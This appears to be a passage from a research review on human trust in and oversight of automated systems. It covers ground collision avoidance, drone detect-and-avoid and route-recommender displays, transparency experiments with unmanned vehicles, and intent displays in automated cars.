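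In another mode, the AI pilot could refuse the analyst's waypoints without giving a reason, and participants found this mode the most frustrating. In a different mode, it proposed new search patterns for the analyst to accept or reject. Participants had the best awareness of the busy scenarios in this mode, perhaps because they had to examine each proposal. Several participants also complained that the aircraft was slow to follow their commands. The screen showed a straight line to the new waypoint, but the aircraft had to fly a curve. The researchers suggest drawing the curve instead.

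### How an intervention feels

How a filter intervenes can matter as much as how often. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people driving in a realistic racing simulator. Its filter applies a barrier condition to a learned estimate of safety, and changes the driver's inputs smoothly and as little as possible. The study compared this filter with unassisted driving and with a conventional filter that makes abrupt corrections at the last moment.

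Drivers reported a greater sense of control, more comfort and more satisfaction with the smooth filter than with the conventional one. Compared with unassisted driving, the smooth filter improved safety and satisfaction without reducing drivers' sense of control. But feeling in control doesn't mean that a driver's trust is well calibrated. A driver who barely notices the corrections may credit a good lap to their own skill, and then take the same corner too fast in a car without the filter.

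These results seem to conflict with those from the F-16, whose pilots wanted a late and aggressive intervention. The difference is probably due to how often people reach the limit. A racing driver is close to it at every corner, so abrupt corrections would constantly disrupt the driving. A fighter pilot may never trigger Auto GCAS in a career, and a system that gently resisted every low pass would interfere with ordinary missions. A drone that often flies near a geofence is more like the racing car.

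### Showing limits or showing a route

Remote pilots of drones must keep away from other aircraft, and software can help by displaying the manoeuvres that are currently safe or by recommending a particular route. Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR and Uppsala University compared these two kinds of display in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (2026). Both only advise the pilot, so neither enforces a limit.

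The first display used ACAS Xu, an existing standard for unmanned aircraft. It marks unsafe headings as yellow bands on a compass and updates them every second. It uses the positions and movements of the two aircraft, but not their planned routes. The second, which NLR developed, draws a recommended route around the other aircraft. It also shows the other aircraft's planned route and how close the two aircraft will come.

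Nine professional remote pilots, who had between 30 and 2,000 hours of drone flying experience, watched videos of both displays in online sessions. Five saw ACAS Xu first and four saw the route display first. The videos showed two encounters, one with the aircraft's paths crossing at 45 degrees and one at 90. A simulated pilot flew the aircraft, so the participants could only judge its manoeuvres.

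| | ACAS Xu bands | Recommended route |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who preferred it (one had no preference) | 0 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Lowest average agreement with the manoeuvres | 42% | 75% |
| Correct identification of the aircraft's tracks | 78% | 81% |

The researchers measured trust by asking participants to choose the statements they agreed with from a list. Each positive statement they chose, such as that the system was reliable, added a point and each negative one subtracted a point, giving a score between −2 and 4. The route display scored higher (p = 0.033). Stroeve and colleagues describe this effect as large but caution that nine people were too few for adequate statistical power. The preference result is clearer, because all eight pilots who expressed a preference agreed, which would happen only about once in 128 experiments if pilots were equally likely to choose either display.

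Pilots mostly understood what the yellow bands meant, but often could not see how following them would get the drone safely past the other aircraft. In the videos, the simulated pilot turned just far enough to leave a band, then turned back as soon as the band moved. This made the drone zigzag, and in the 45-degree encounter it ended up flying alongside the other aircraft instead of passing it.

The design of the comparison favoured the route display. The simulated pilot followed the nearest edge of the bands, whereas several participants said they would have made a larger turn and passed behind the other aircraft, which the bands permitted. Pilots who could fly the drone themselves might have rated ACAS Xu more highly. The route display also had information about both aircraft's plans that ACAS Xu lacked, and Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that ACAS Xu may do better in other kinds of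 encounter. Some of the extra trust in the route display may therefore be due to better advice rather than to the way the advice was displayed.

One participant suggested combining the two displays by showing the recommended route on top of the bands, so that a pilot could see both the advice and the limits behind it. If air traffic control rejected the route, the pilot would still know which other headings were safe.

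### Learned controllers with a pilot aboard

The X-62A, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, falls between Auto GCAS and a drone because an AI agent can control it with people aboard. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent carried out 27 intercepts over eight flights, using data from an operational sensor to find a live target. In a separate series of flights, announced in February 2026, an agent practised evading missiles. *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* (Stickney, 2026) reports that people supervised the agent throughout and could override it.

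Auto GCAS is software that corrects a pilot's mistakes, whereas on the X-62A a pilot has to correct the software's mistakes, so the override is limited by the pilot's judgement and reaction time. The number of intercepts shows what the agent can do but does not measure how much the pilots trusted it. No trust ratings from these flights appear to have been published. How often pilots took over would partly measure their reliance on the agent, although a test pilot may take over because the test plan requires it.

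Agbeyibor and colleagues cite live dogfight experiments in which the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory assessed pilots' trust in an autonomous agent using eye tracking, heart recordings and other physiological measures. One analysis compared these measures with the pilots' own ratings and found the measures useful. But a racing heart could come from distrust of the agent, hard manoeuvring or excitement.

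### How far the Auto GCAS results apply to drones

Auto GCAS shows that people can trust a machine that takes control from them without their approval. According to Niedober and colleagues, 65% of test pilots chose a level of automation in which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. But these pilots only had to trust the limit, because they flew the aircraft themselves the rest of the time and knew why they were flying low. The supervisor of a delivery drone must also trust the planner that operates within the limit, and Auto GCAS provides no evidence about trust in a planner.

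The recovery is also much easier to predict than most interventions on a drone, because it is always the same manoeuvre and pilots already know how to fly it. A filter that makes the smallest safe change to a planner's command can turn the drone in almost any direction, depending on the wind, the obstacle and the original command. Even an operator who has seen many of these corrections could fail to predict the next one.

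A remote operator would also find it harder to judge whether an intervention was necessary. The 1.5-second threshold came from pilots who could see the ground approaching and pull up at once. Remote pilots in an earlier simulation of ACAS Xu took about 17 seconds on average to respond to its guidance, including time spent talking to air traffic control. An operator who takes that long to respond could be surprised by a correction 1.5 seconds before a collision, but might consider one 20 seconds before reasonable.

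Drone designers could still copy the Auto GCAS team's method for finding its threshold. They could ask operators to fly towards a geofence or another aircraft, record when each operator turns away, and set the filter to act slightly later. This works only if the operator can see the hazard and recognise the last moment to avoid it. There may be no such moment when a planner must choose between the north and south sides of a storm, and the operator needs to know which side the planner will choose and why.

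## Showing drone operators what the vehicles intend and why

In most experiments on intent displays for unmanned vehicles, software proposes a plan, a person accepts or rejects it, and the researchers vary how much the screen shows about the plan. The researchers decide beforehand which plans are wrong, so they can calculate the hit rate and correct rejection rate that Trujillo's experiment could not provide.

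### One assignment at three levels

In this invented example, a supervisor has to send one of two drones to search a stretch of coast. The commander weights arriving quickly at 40%, staying undetected at 40% and saving fuel at 20%. Each weight goes to whichever drone does better on that measure, and the drone with the larger total is the right choice. A thunderstorm on drone 1's path will add 10 minutes to its flight.

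| | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to arrive | 20 + 10 = 30 | 25 | 40% |
| Ease of detection (lower is better) | 30 | 40 | 40% |
| Fuel used | 50 | 35 | 20% |

Drone 2 is better on time and fuel, which are worth 60% together, so the software should recommend it. A display based on the SAT model could present the recommendation like this:

| SAT level | What the screen adds |
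|---|---|
| 1 | Plan A is drone 2, with its route drawn on the map |
| 2 | Drone 2 is quicker because a storm delays drone 1, and it uses less fuel, but it is easier to detect |
| 3 | Drone 2 should arrive in 25 minutes, though the storm may drift onto its route and add up to 8 |

Now suppose the software overlooks the storm. It calculates that drone 1 will arrive in 20 minutes and makes it Plan A, because drone 1 is now better on arrival time and detection, which together carry 80% of the weight. At level 1, the supervisor sees only the wrong drone's name and route. At level 2, the screen lists a quick arrival as a reason for choosing drone 1. The supervisor can find the mistake by comparing this reason with the storm on the map, but the list alone makes the wrong drone look like a sensible choice.

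### Early experiments with reasons and uncertainty

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle. A software agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's wishes, made the preferred plan wrong.

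One display gave only the plan. Another added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The fullest display also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, and made the matching icons partly transparent. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, reports the acceptance and rejection rates. The last column below combines them, weighted by the experiment's ratio of five right plans to three wrong ones.

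| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The reasons helped participants with both kinds of decision. The statements of uncertainty helped almost only with rejecting wrong plans. Participants trusted the agent's choices more with the fullest display than with the plan alone, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

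This is the best result for transparency in this line of research, but the experiment made wrong plans fairly easy to reject. The agent was wrong so often that participants had good reason to check it. Bhaskara also notes that the supporting information on the screen was always accurate, even when the plan was wrong, so participants could trust that information and only had to consider what the agent didn't know.

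Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar set of displays in a base-defence task. With the fuller displays, participants performed better and had better-calibrated trust, and did not report significantly more workload. They took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

An earlier study by Stowers's group, which Bhaskara describes, presented uncertainty about the environment in a particularly helpful way. The display might state that the time needed to search for a man was unknown, and that the plan assumed he would be found quickly. Operators can check that assumption against what they know. If they know the man is hiding, they can reject the plan without knowing how the agent calculated it. Participants accepted more correct plans with this display than with any other, but rated it the least usable.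 The researchers did not report whether either difference was statistically significant.

Showing uncertainty had less effect in studies of a simulated robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, divided 45 students into three groups. The first saw the robot's current status, the second also saw its reasons, and the third saw projections and uncertainty as well. Trust rose during the experiment only in the second group. All three groups answered questions about the situation equally well.

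In a later study of the squad robot by Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues, also described by Bhaskara, participants understood and predicted the situation best when the display included the robot's projected use of resources. They lost this advantage when the display also showed uncertainty by making some of the resource blocks semi-opaque. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) similarly reports from two studies that transparency raised trust, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Selkowitz and Stowers co-authored that paper, so its experiments may not be separate from theirs.

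Trust ratings alone cannot show whether displaying uncertainty helps. The Mercado experiment is more informative because it measured which plans people rejected.

All these displays concerned uncertainty about the outside world. Software can also display a confidence level for its own advice, but Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) found in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that this did not make people's decisions more accurate.

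### How much reasoning to show

RoboLeader is a software agent that the US Army Research Laboratory developed to help one person manage a team of robots. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments that used it to study *complacency*, which here means accepting the agent's suggestions without enough checking. Participants supervised a convoy of their own vehicle, an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle while answering messages from their commanders and looking out for threats. When something happened on the route, RoboLeader recommended a detour, which participants could accept or refuse.

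Different groups received different amounts of explanation. One group saw only the recommendation to change route. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third saw both, plus the age of the report behind the reason, for example one hour.

In the first experiment, participants had information about conditions on their current route but not on the detour. Those who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. Adding the report's age removed this benefit. Seeing the reason did not change how often participants refused good recommendations, so it had not simply made them more suspicious.

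The report's age is relevant, so it is odd that showing it did harm. Wright and colleagues attribute the effect to ambiguity. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted, and participants had no rule for deciding how much an old report should count. Someone who is also watching for threats may respond to that uncertainty by accepting the recommendation.

The group that saw only the reason used RoboLeader best. According to Bhaskara, that group had the lowest average trust score, and the group that also saw the report's age had the highest.

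In the second experiment, participants could see conditions on both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on complacency, perhaps because people could compare the routes themselves. Information about the report's age still seemed to encourage hasty acceptance. Individual differences affected the results more than in the first experiment. Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about their surroundings can offset some of the harm from a confusing explanation.

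Projections can also hurt performance. In another study that Bhaskara reviews, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers with a robot, and they used more fuel when they saw a graph of predicted consequences alongside the reasons than when they saw the reasons alone.

### The vehicle-selection task

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have studied transparency in a series of experiments with a task like the coastal search. Participants see a map with two vehicles, which may travel by air, land or water. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, discoverability and fuel use. The map also shows four environmental factors, such as a thunderstorm, and participants should consider only those on a vehicle's path. A software adviser called the Recommender names one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B.

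With low transparency, a table shows how much weight the Recommender gives each score. With high transparency, the table also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each measure, and bar graphs show how the Recommender reached its scores. A symbol above a bar means the Recommender included that factor, and a number shows how much the factor added to or subtracted from the score. A green outline marks the better vehicle on each measure.

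The Recommender makes mistakes by missing a relevant factor or miscalculating its effect, and the graphs contain the same mistakes. If it misses the thunderstorm, drone 1's bar shows 20 minutes with no storm symbol and may have a green outline. A participant has to compare the graph with the map to catch the error.

Some errors do not change the answer. If the Recommender adds 6 minutes for the storm instead of 10, drone 1 takes 26 minutes and is still slower than drone 2. The researchers included such errors so that participants could not simply reject Plan A whenever they noticed something wrong.

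Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, divided 193 participants into four groups. The Recommender was 65% reliable for two groups and 90% reliable for the other two. At each level, one group saw only the Recommender's final scores and comparisons, while the other also saw how it had calculated the scores. Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the information was accurate, and a correct acceptance of Plan A counted as a hit only if both answers were right.

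| | Final scores only | Scores and calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |

Participants made decisions faster with the fuller display, even though it contained more information. Gegoff and colleagues think this was because their display used symbols and graphs, whereas most earlier studies used text. Participants could also check the display's arithmetic instead of doing it themselves.

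Showing the calculation also kept participants from underusing the less reliable Recommender. Without the calculation, their hit rate was lower when the Recommender was 65% reliable than when it was 90% reliable. Reliability made no significant difference once the calculation was shown, presumably because participants could judge each recommendation on its merits.

Seeing the calculation did not help participants reject wrong advice overall. Among those who saw it, the correct rejection rate was 76% with the 65% reliable adviser but only 65% with the 90% reliable one. This drop could be a sensible use of attention, since checking would find an error in about one mission in three with the less reliable adviser but only one in ten with the more reliable one. However, the evidence for the drop is modest, because the overall test found no significant interaction between reliability and transparency.

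The results for trust differed from those for performance. On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust in the less reliable Recommender at 2.30 and in the more reliable one at 3.14, but showing the calculation had no effect on trust.

### Letting operators choose what to see

If people do not read a full display carefully, one solution might be to show the details only on request, since somebody who asks for an explanation presumably wants to use it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in two experiments with a Recommender that gave the right advice 80% of the time.

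In the first experiment, 73 students completed 150 missions each. They saw low transparency in 50 missions and high transparency in another 50, in random order. In the remaining 50 they chose the level themselves. Before each mission they had six seconds to look at the weights and environmental factors, and then rated how difficult the mission would be.

The students chose high transparency in 39% of the missions where they had a choice. Twelve never chose it and four always did. Overall, students chose it for missions they considered harder, with an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10 compared with 3.9 for the others. They chose it in 40% of missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus and 37% of the rest, but this difference was not significant.

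Choosing the transparency level did not improve accuracy. The hit rate was 91%, about the same as the 92% with high transparency throughout and better than the 88% with low transparency. No display made wrong advice easier to reject. Participants reported a higher workload after the missions in which they had to choose.

Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that the six-second preview and the constant switching between displays had weakened the effect of transparency. For the second experiment, with 88 new students, they removed the preview and put each type of display in its own block of 50 missions. Students could now request more detail at any time during a mission. They requested it in 43% of missions (an average of 41% over the two experiments), but again their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display.

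The conditions were fairly favourable for the idea, because the extra information appeared without delay and did not clutter the screen. People may have avoided the information because it meant more reading, or they may have been bad at recognising when they needed it.

Another possible reason is that the missions that looked difficult, for which students asked for details, were not necessarily the ones the Recommender got wrong. If it misses a storm in a mission that looks easy, the supervisor has little reason to request the explanation that would reveal the mistake. In the first experiment, students had to choose the level before seeing the Recommender's advice.

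Tatasciore and colleagues know of one earlier study of transparency on request. Its participants asked for more information in 68% of trials. They decided faster and trusted the system more than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and were about as accurate. Letting people choose may therefore save time compared with a compulsory explanation, but neither study found that it improves their decisions.

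### What the combined evidence shows

Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled the differences between high and low transparency across six experiments with the vehicle-selection task, four earlier ones and their own two. They gave more weight to experiments with more precise results and left some experiments out of particular comparisons, for example when the researchers had controlled the time available for a decision.

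| Measure | Effect of high transparency |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | Higher |
| Correct rejection rate | No significant difference |
| Ability to tell right advice from wrong | Better |
| Tendency to agree with the Recommender | Stronger |
| Decision time | Shorter |
| Workload | Lower |
| Trust and usability ratings | Higher |

The pooled result is more reliable than the result of any one of the six experiments, and it includes the disappointing results from 2025. But the experiments came from one research group and used a very similar task, so the analysis can't show whether the benefits extend to other displays and vehicles.

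Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that transparency made no difference to accuracy in some earlier studies, and that it has sometimes made people less accurate by encouraging them to agree with the software.

Wider reviews are more positive about transparency. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) describes studies in which transparency increased correct acceptances and correct rejections. It also reports some evidence that operators started evasive manoeuvres with drones sooner when transparency was higher. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite this review and a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens among work that links transparency to more accurate use of automation, with no increase in decision time or perceived workload.

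These conclusions are compatible with the Western Australian results if "accuracy" means the share of all decisions that are correct. When most advice is right, a higher hit rate raises this share even if people don't reject wrong advice more often. The evidence also overlaps, because the systematic review includes a study that used the Recommender.

The fullest display helped people reject wrong plans in the Mercado experiment but not in Western Australia. This difference is harder to explain, but a likely reason is where the errors were. Mercado's agent gave accurate reasons but lacked some outside information, so a statement of uncertainty could direct people to what was missing. The Recommender's mistakes were in the graphs themselves, and participants had to notice a missing symbol or a wrong number. Mercado's agent was also wrong almost twice as often as the Recommender in the 2025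 study, which gave people more reason to look for errors.

### How one display can raise both accuracy and automation bias

*Signal detection theory* separates how well people can tell right advice from wrong and how readily they agree. Imagine that the supervisor forms an impression of how good each plan looks, and accepts it if the impression is strong enough. Right plans tend to look better than wrong ones, but the two overlap. Let H be the hit rate and F the share of wrong advice that the supervisor accepts. Then:

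d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A larger d′ means the supervisor discriminates better, and a negative c means they lean towards agreeing.

In the first experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, c averaged −0.30 with low transparency and −0.48 with high transparency, while d′ did not change significantly. The next table starts from values close to the low-transparency result and adds two invented improvements. The Recommender is right in 80 of 100 missions.

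| | d′ | c | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 1.76 | −0.30 | 88% | 72% | 85 |
| Better discrimination | 2.20 | −0.30 | 92% | 79% | 89 |
| Better discrimination and more agreement | 2.20 | −0.55 | 95% | 71% | 90 |

The last row has the same pattern as the pooled analysis. The supervisor distinguishes correct from wrong advice better than with the basic display and makes more correct decisions, but rejects wrong advice slightly less often. Because the supervisor is also more inclined to agree, all of the improvement comes from accepting correct advice more often.

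A display like the Recommender's could easily have this effect. When the advice is right, the bars match the map and the supervisor can confirm the plan quickly. If the Recommender has missed a storm, the bars still show a neat comparison, with a green outline around the option that appears best. The supervisor must then look for something missing from the comparison, after many missions in which the same check found no problem.

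A supervisor is sometimes right to agree more often. If both kinds of error are equally serious and the adviser is right 80% of the time, a supervisor with the basic display would get the most decisions right with a c of about −0.8. The students in the experiment agreed less often than that. But if accepting a wrong plan is four times as serious as refusing a right one, the best value of c is 0, and any lean towards agreeing does harm. If it is ten times as serious, the errors in the table, weighted by seriousness, total 66 with the basic display, 49 with better discrimination alone and 62 when the tendency to agree also grows.

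Limits on a drone's behaviour can reduce the harm done when an operator accepts a wrong plan. If the drone cannot enter a storm, cross its geofence or use its battery reserve, a bad plan may waste only some time or fuel, and it may be reasonable for the operator to agree quickly. Without those limits, agreeing quickly could lead to a crash.

A negative c is not enough to show automation bias, because it does not measure whether people checked the plans. A supervisor who examines every plan but wants strong evidence before overruling the software could have the same c as one who accepts half the plans unread. Gegoff and colleagues therefore recommend eye tracking, or displays that hide information until the participant uncovers it.

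Designers could also add a separate program that compares the hazards on the map with those in the Recommender's calculation and marks, for the operator, any that the Recommender left out. This program would need to get its list of hazards from a source other than the Recommender, for the same reason that the cognition envelope does not rely on the language model's own judgement.

### Army aviators and automation that takes over

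All the experiments described so far gave people advice or information about vehicles. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, studied software that takes over part of the work. Twenty-four US Army aviators each completed four test sessions, doing several simple cockpit-like tasks at once. A model estimated their workload, and the software could take over a task when they needed relief.

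The researchers varied the display and the way control passed to the software. A transparent display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions, while an opaque one did not. With voluntary handoff, the aviator decided whether the software should take over, and with forced handoff it took over by itself.

Transparent displays increased the aviators' workload, and the aviators understood and predicted the situation better with opaque ones. Transparency did not significantly affect trust. With voluntary handoff, aviators trusted the automation more, relied on it more appropriately, and spent less time watching a task that the software was already doing.

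The increase in workload seems to contradict the Western Australian results, probably because the displays served different purposes. The Recommender's graphs helped students with a calculation they had to make anyway. The aviators already had several tasks to watch, and an explanation of the automation gave them one more thing to read.

Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoff as the default, and transparency only at selected times or on demand. That may keep workload down, but it depends on operators knowing when they need an explanation, and the students in Western Australia did not benefit from choosing when to see one. The aviators' test also did not involve supervising drones or judging a planner's routes. Its strongest lesson for drone designers is probably that operators may trust a vehicle's new plan more if they can approve it before it takes effect,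 provided there is time.

### From students to supervisors

Most participants in the vehicle experiments were students with less than an hour of instruction, so the experiments may underestimate the benefit of transparency. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students who had high transparency in their first block of 50 missions did no better than those with low transparency. In the last block, those with high transparency were faster and better at telling right advice from wrong. People apparently need practice to use the graphs, and trained operators would have much more of it.

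Experience could also make operators check less. Students received feedback after every mission, so they knew how often the Recommender was wrong, which was fairly often. A commercial planner might make a serious mistake once in a thousand flights. If people check less when reliability rises from 65% to 90%, they may check even less at 99.9%, though none of these experiments tested an adviser that reliable. Operators in the field may also never learn that a plan they accepted was worse than the alternative.

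Real supervisors also have other work and limited time. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, transparency did not protect people against the harmful effects of time pressure or extra tasks. If one person supervises ten drones and each changes its route every five minutes, there are 120 new plans to check every hour. Checking them all would take 27 minutes of that hour at 13.5 seconds each, the average time for a correct decision with Gegoff's fuller display.

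The most important difference may be that a vehicle which replans by itself does not wait for the operator to decide. In the laboratory, participants had to choose Plan A or Plan B, so they at least considered the choice. A supervisor whose drone has already turned south must notice the change, judge it and decide whether to intervene, and doing nothing has the same effect as accepting the plan. The squad robot studies are closer to this situation because participants watched a robot that chose its own actions, but these studies measured understanding and trust, not whether people would have stopped the robot.

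In a more realistic experiment, trained operators would supervise several drones that change their routes without the operators' approval. Most of the new routes would be good, a few would be wrong, and the operators would have other work to do. Researchers could then measure how often operators using each display stopped bad routes and how often they interrupted good ones.

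## Showing drivers what an automated car intends

An automated car, like a drone that replans by itself, acts without waiting for approval, but its driver has much less time to intervene than the drone's operator. At 100 km/h the car travels 28 metres every second. If it is heading for a stopped lorry that its software has not detected, the driver may have only a few seconds to notice, decide and brake.

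### Supervisors, fallback drivers and passengers

What a display needs to show depends on the job of the person behind the wheel. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into numbered levels, and three of them give that person very different jobs:

- At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises it continuously. The car may fail without any warning, so the driver needs to see a mistake while it is still developing.
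- At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. The driver then needs to learn quickly what is wrong and what to do about it.
- At Level 4, the car deals with its own failures inside its operational design domain. The person aboard is a passenger, who may want to know why the car has stopped but does not have to act.

The time available to take over also differs, and a Level 2 driver has no guaranteed time. In the simulator experiment *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), the takeover request came seven seconds before a collision. UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) describes a simulated car that let people sleep with the seat reclined and gave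 them 30 seconds to take over before it came to a standstill.

A display that works well for passengers may be dangerous for drivers who must supervise the car. A passenger who trusts a Level 4 car enough to read a book does no harm, but a Level 2 driver who does the same is no longer supervising. Many studies of intent displays in cars have tested only passengers.

### What each kind of display reveals

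Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian stepping into the road, and its software has not detected her. Four kinds of display might help the driver realise this in time.

The first is a *planned path*, a line drawn on the road ahead to show where the car will go. If the line runs through the pedestrian, the driver can see the conflict directly. In the simulator study *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), the line covered the next three to five seconds of driving. The table compares the line's length with a driver's stopping distance, assuming 1.5 seconds to react and braking at 6 m/s².

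| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Length of a 3-second line | Length of a 5-second line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 37 m | 42 m | 69 m |
| 100 km/h | 106 m | 83 m | 139 m |

At 50 km/h, the longer line reaches the pedestrian 2.3 seconds before the driver has to react, and the shorter line reaches her only about a third of a second before. At 100 km/h, the shorter line does not cover the stopping distance, though the driver might still be able to steer around her.

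The car can announce its next manoeuvre, such as a lane change, earlier because it often plans it well in advance. Seven seconds is enough for a driver to check the mirrors and cancel the manoeuvre. But the car can't announce an emergency stop before it has detected the emergency, and in this example it never detects it.

Boxes around detected objects show what the car has noticed, but a box around the pedestrian does not guarantee that the car will brake for her. If the car fails to detect her, the failure appears as a missing box, which is easy to overlook for the same reason as the missing storm symbol in the vehicle-selection task. While she is hidden behind a parked van, the driver cannot tell from a missing box whether the system is detecting pedestrians properly, because even a perfect camera could not see her.

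A spoken explanation lets the driver keep watching the road, but speech is slow. At 150 words a minute, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes almost three seconds, whereas "Obstacle ahead" takes less than one. Neither message helps when the car fails to detect a pedestrian, because the car can only announce obstacles it has detected.

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design framework but does not test it. The framework recommends explaining reasons and future plans when people have time to think, and using short cues when they have to act at once.

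### Early experiments with spoken messages

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) tested whether a car should announce what it is doing or explain why. Sixty-four students each drove a simulator for about half an hour. They steered the car themselves, but it braked automatically for obstacles such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both combined in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

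Students who heard only that the car was braking drove over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both that it was braking and why. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing nothing. Students liked the reason alone best and felt most negative about the combined message, even though those who heard it drove most safely.

Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to their own steering. The evidence is fairly weak. The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge result was significant. Its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, or about 0.065 after correcting for six comparisons. The students also drove throughout, which is a different task from supervising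 a car that steers itself.

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on the timing of explanations. Thirty-two people each took four drives of six to eight minutes in a simulated Level 4 car. Each drive included three unexpected events, such as a police car approaching or a sudden change of route. On one drive the car explained its action seven seconds beforehand, and on another it did so within a second afterwards. On a third it explained its planned action and asked for permission, and on the fourth it gave no explanation.

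Du and colleagues found that people trusted the car most when it explained its actions before taking them. Trust ratings were significantly higher than when it explained them afterwards (p = 0.018) or not at all (p = 0.013). The early and late explanations averaged together did not produce significantly more trust than no explanation. Explanations seem to help mainly by preparing people for what is about to happen. Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between conditions.

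People gave the car no higher trust ratings when it asked permission than when it stayed silent, and they considered it less intelligent when it asked than when it explained and then acted. The army aviators in the study by Vogl and colleagues, by contrast, trusted automation more when they decided whether it took over. The car's questions may explain the difference, since a competent driver wouldn't need to ask whether to pull over for a police vehicle.

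Du and colleagues paired each kind of explanation with a different set of three events, so some of the difference in trust could come from the events. For example, a lorry stopped abruptly in the drive with late explanations but not in the drive with early ones. Participants were told not to take over the car, and none did, so the study measured attitudes and not reliance.

### Displays that drivers had to act on

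Wang and colleagues tested whether displays help drivers take over when a Level 2 car fails silently, meaning it misses a hazard and gives no warning. They recruited 48 drivers who were familiar with driver assistance. On the simulated view through the windscreen, one group saw coloured boxes around detected objects and another saw the planned path as a green line. A third group saw both and a fourth saw neither. Half of the 48 drove by day and half by night.

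Every driver experienced six silent failures. Three involved a visible hazard, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three involved a hazard that was hidden at first, for example behind a parked vehicle. The displays reproduced the car's mistakes by leaving out a box, drawing the path through the hazard, or both.

The boxes improved *situation awareness* the most, which is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. The planned path raised trust the most. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers indirectly, by improving awareness.

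The boxes' better results are somewhat surprising, since a path drawn through a pedestrian should be easier to notice than a missing box. Perhaps boxes encourage drivers to look around the whole scene, while a line draws their eyes to the road directly ahead. Drivers trusted the car more when it showed its planned path, but that is not clearly a benefit in a study of failures, where the line could point straight at the hazard. They may have found the car easier to understand, or they may have trusted it too much.

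The experiment comes closer to real supervision than most, but it tested only 12 drivers per display. Six failures in one session also give drivers a strong reason to stay alert, so someone who encounters one silent failure in a year of commuting may react differently.

Zhou, Luo and Kaner (2025), in *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, compared three head-up displays for cars. One showed a simple drawing of the car and its lane, another showed a detailed miniature of the surrounding traffic, and the third used augmented reality to place markings over the real road. Eighteen young drivers watched videos on a desktop screen and pressed a key or clicked a mouse when they would have taken over.

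In moderately complex traffic, participants pressed a key about 0.8 seconds after the first visible sign of danger with augmented reality, and 1.7 seconds after with the detailed miniature. A driver has to match each car in the miniature to one on the road, whereas an overlay is already in the right place. But only six people saw each combination of display and traffic, and the key press did not test the hardest part of a takeover, regaining control of a moving car.

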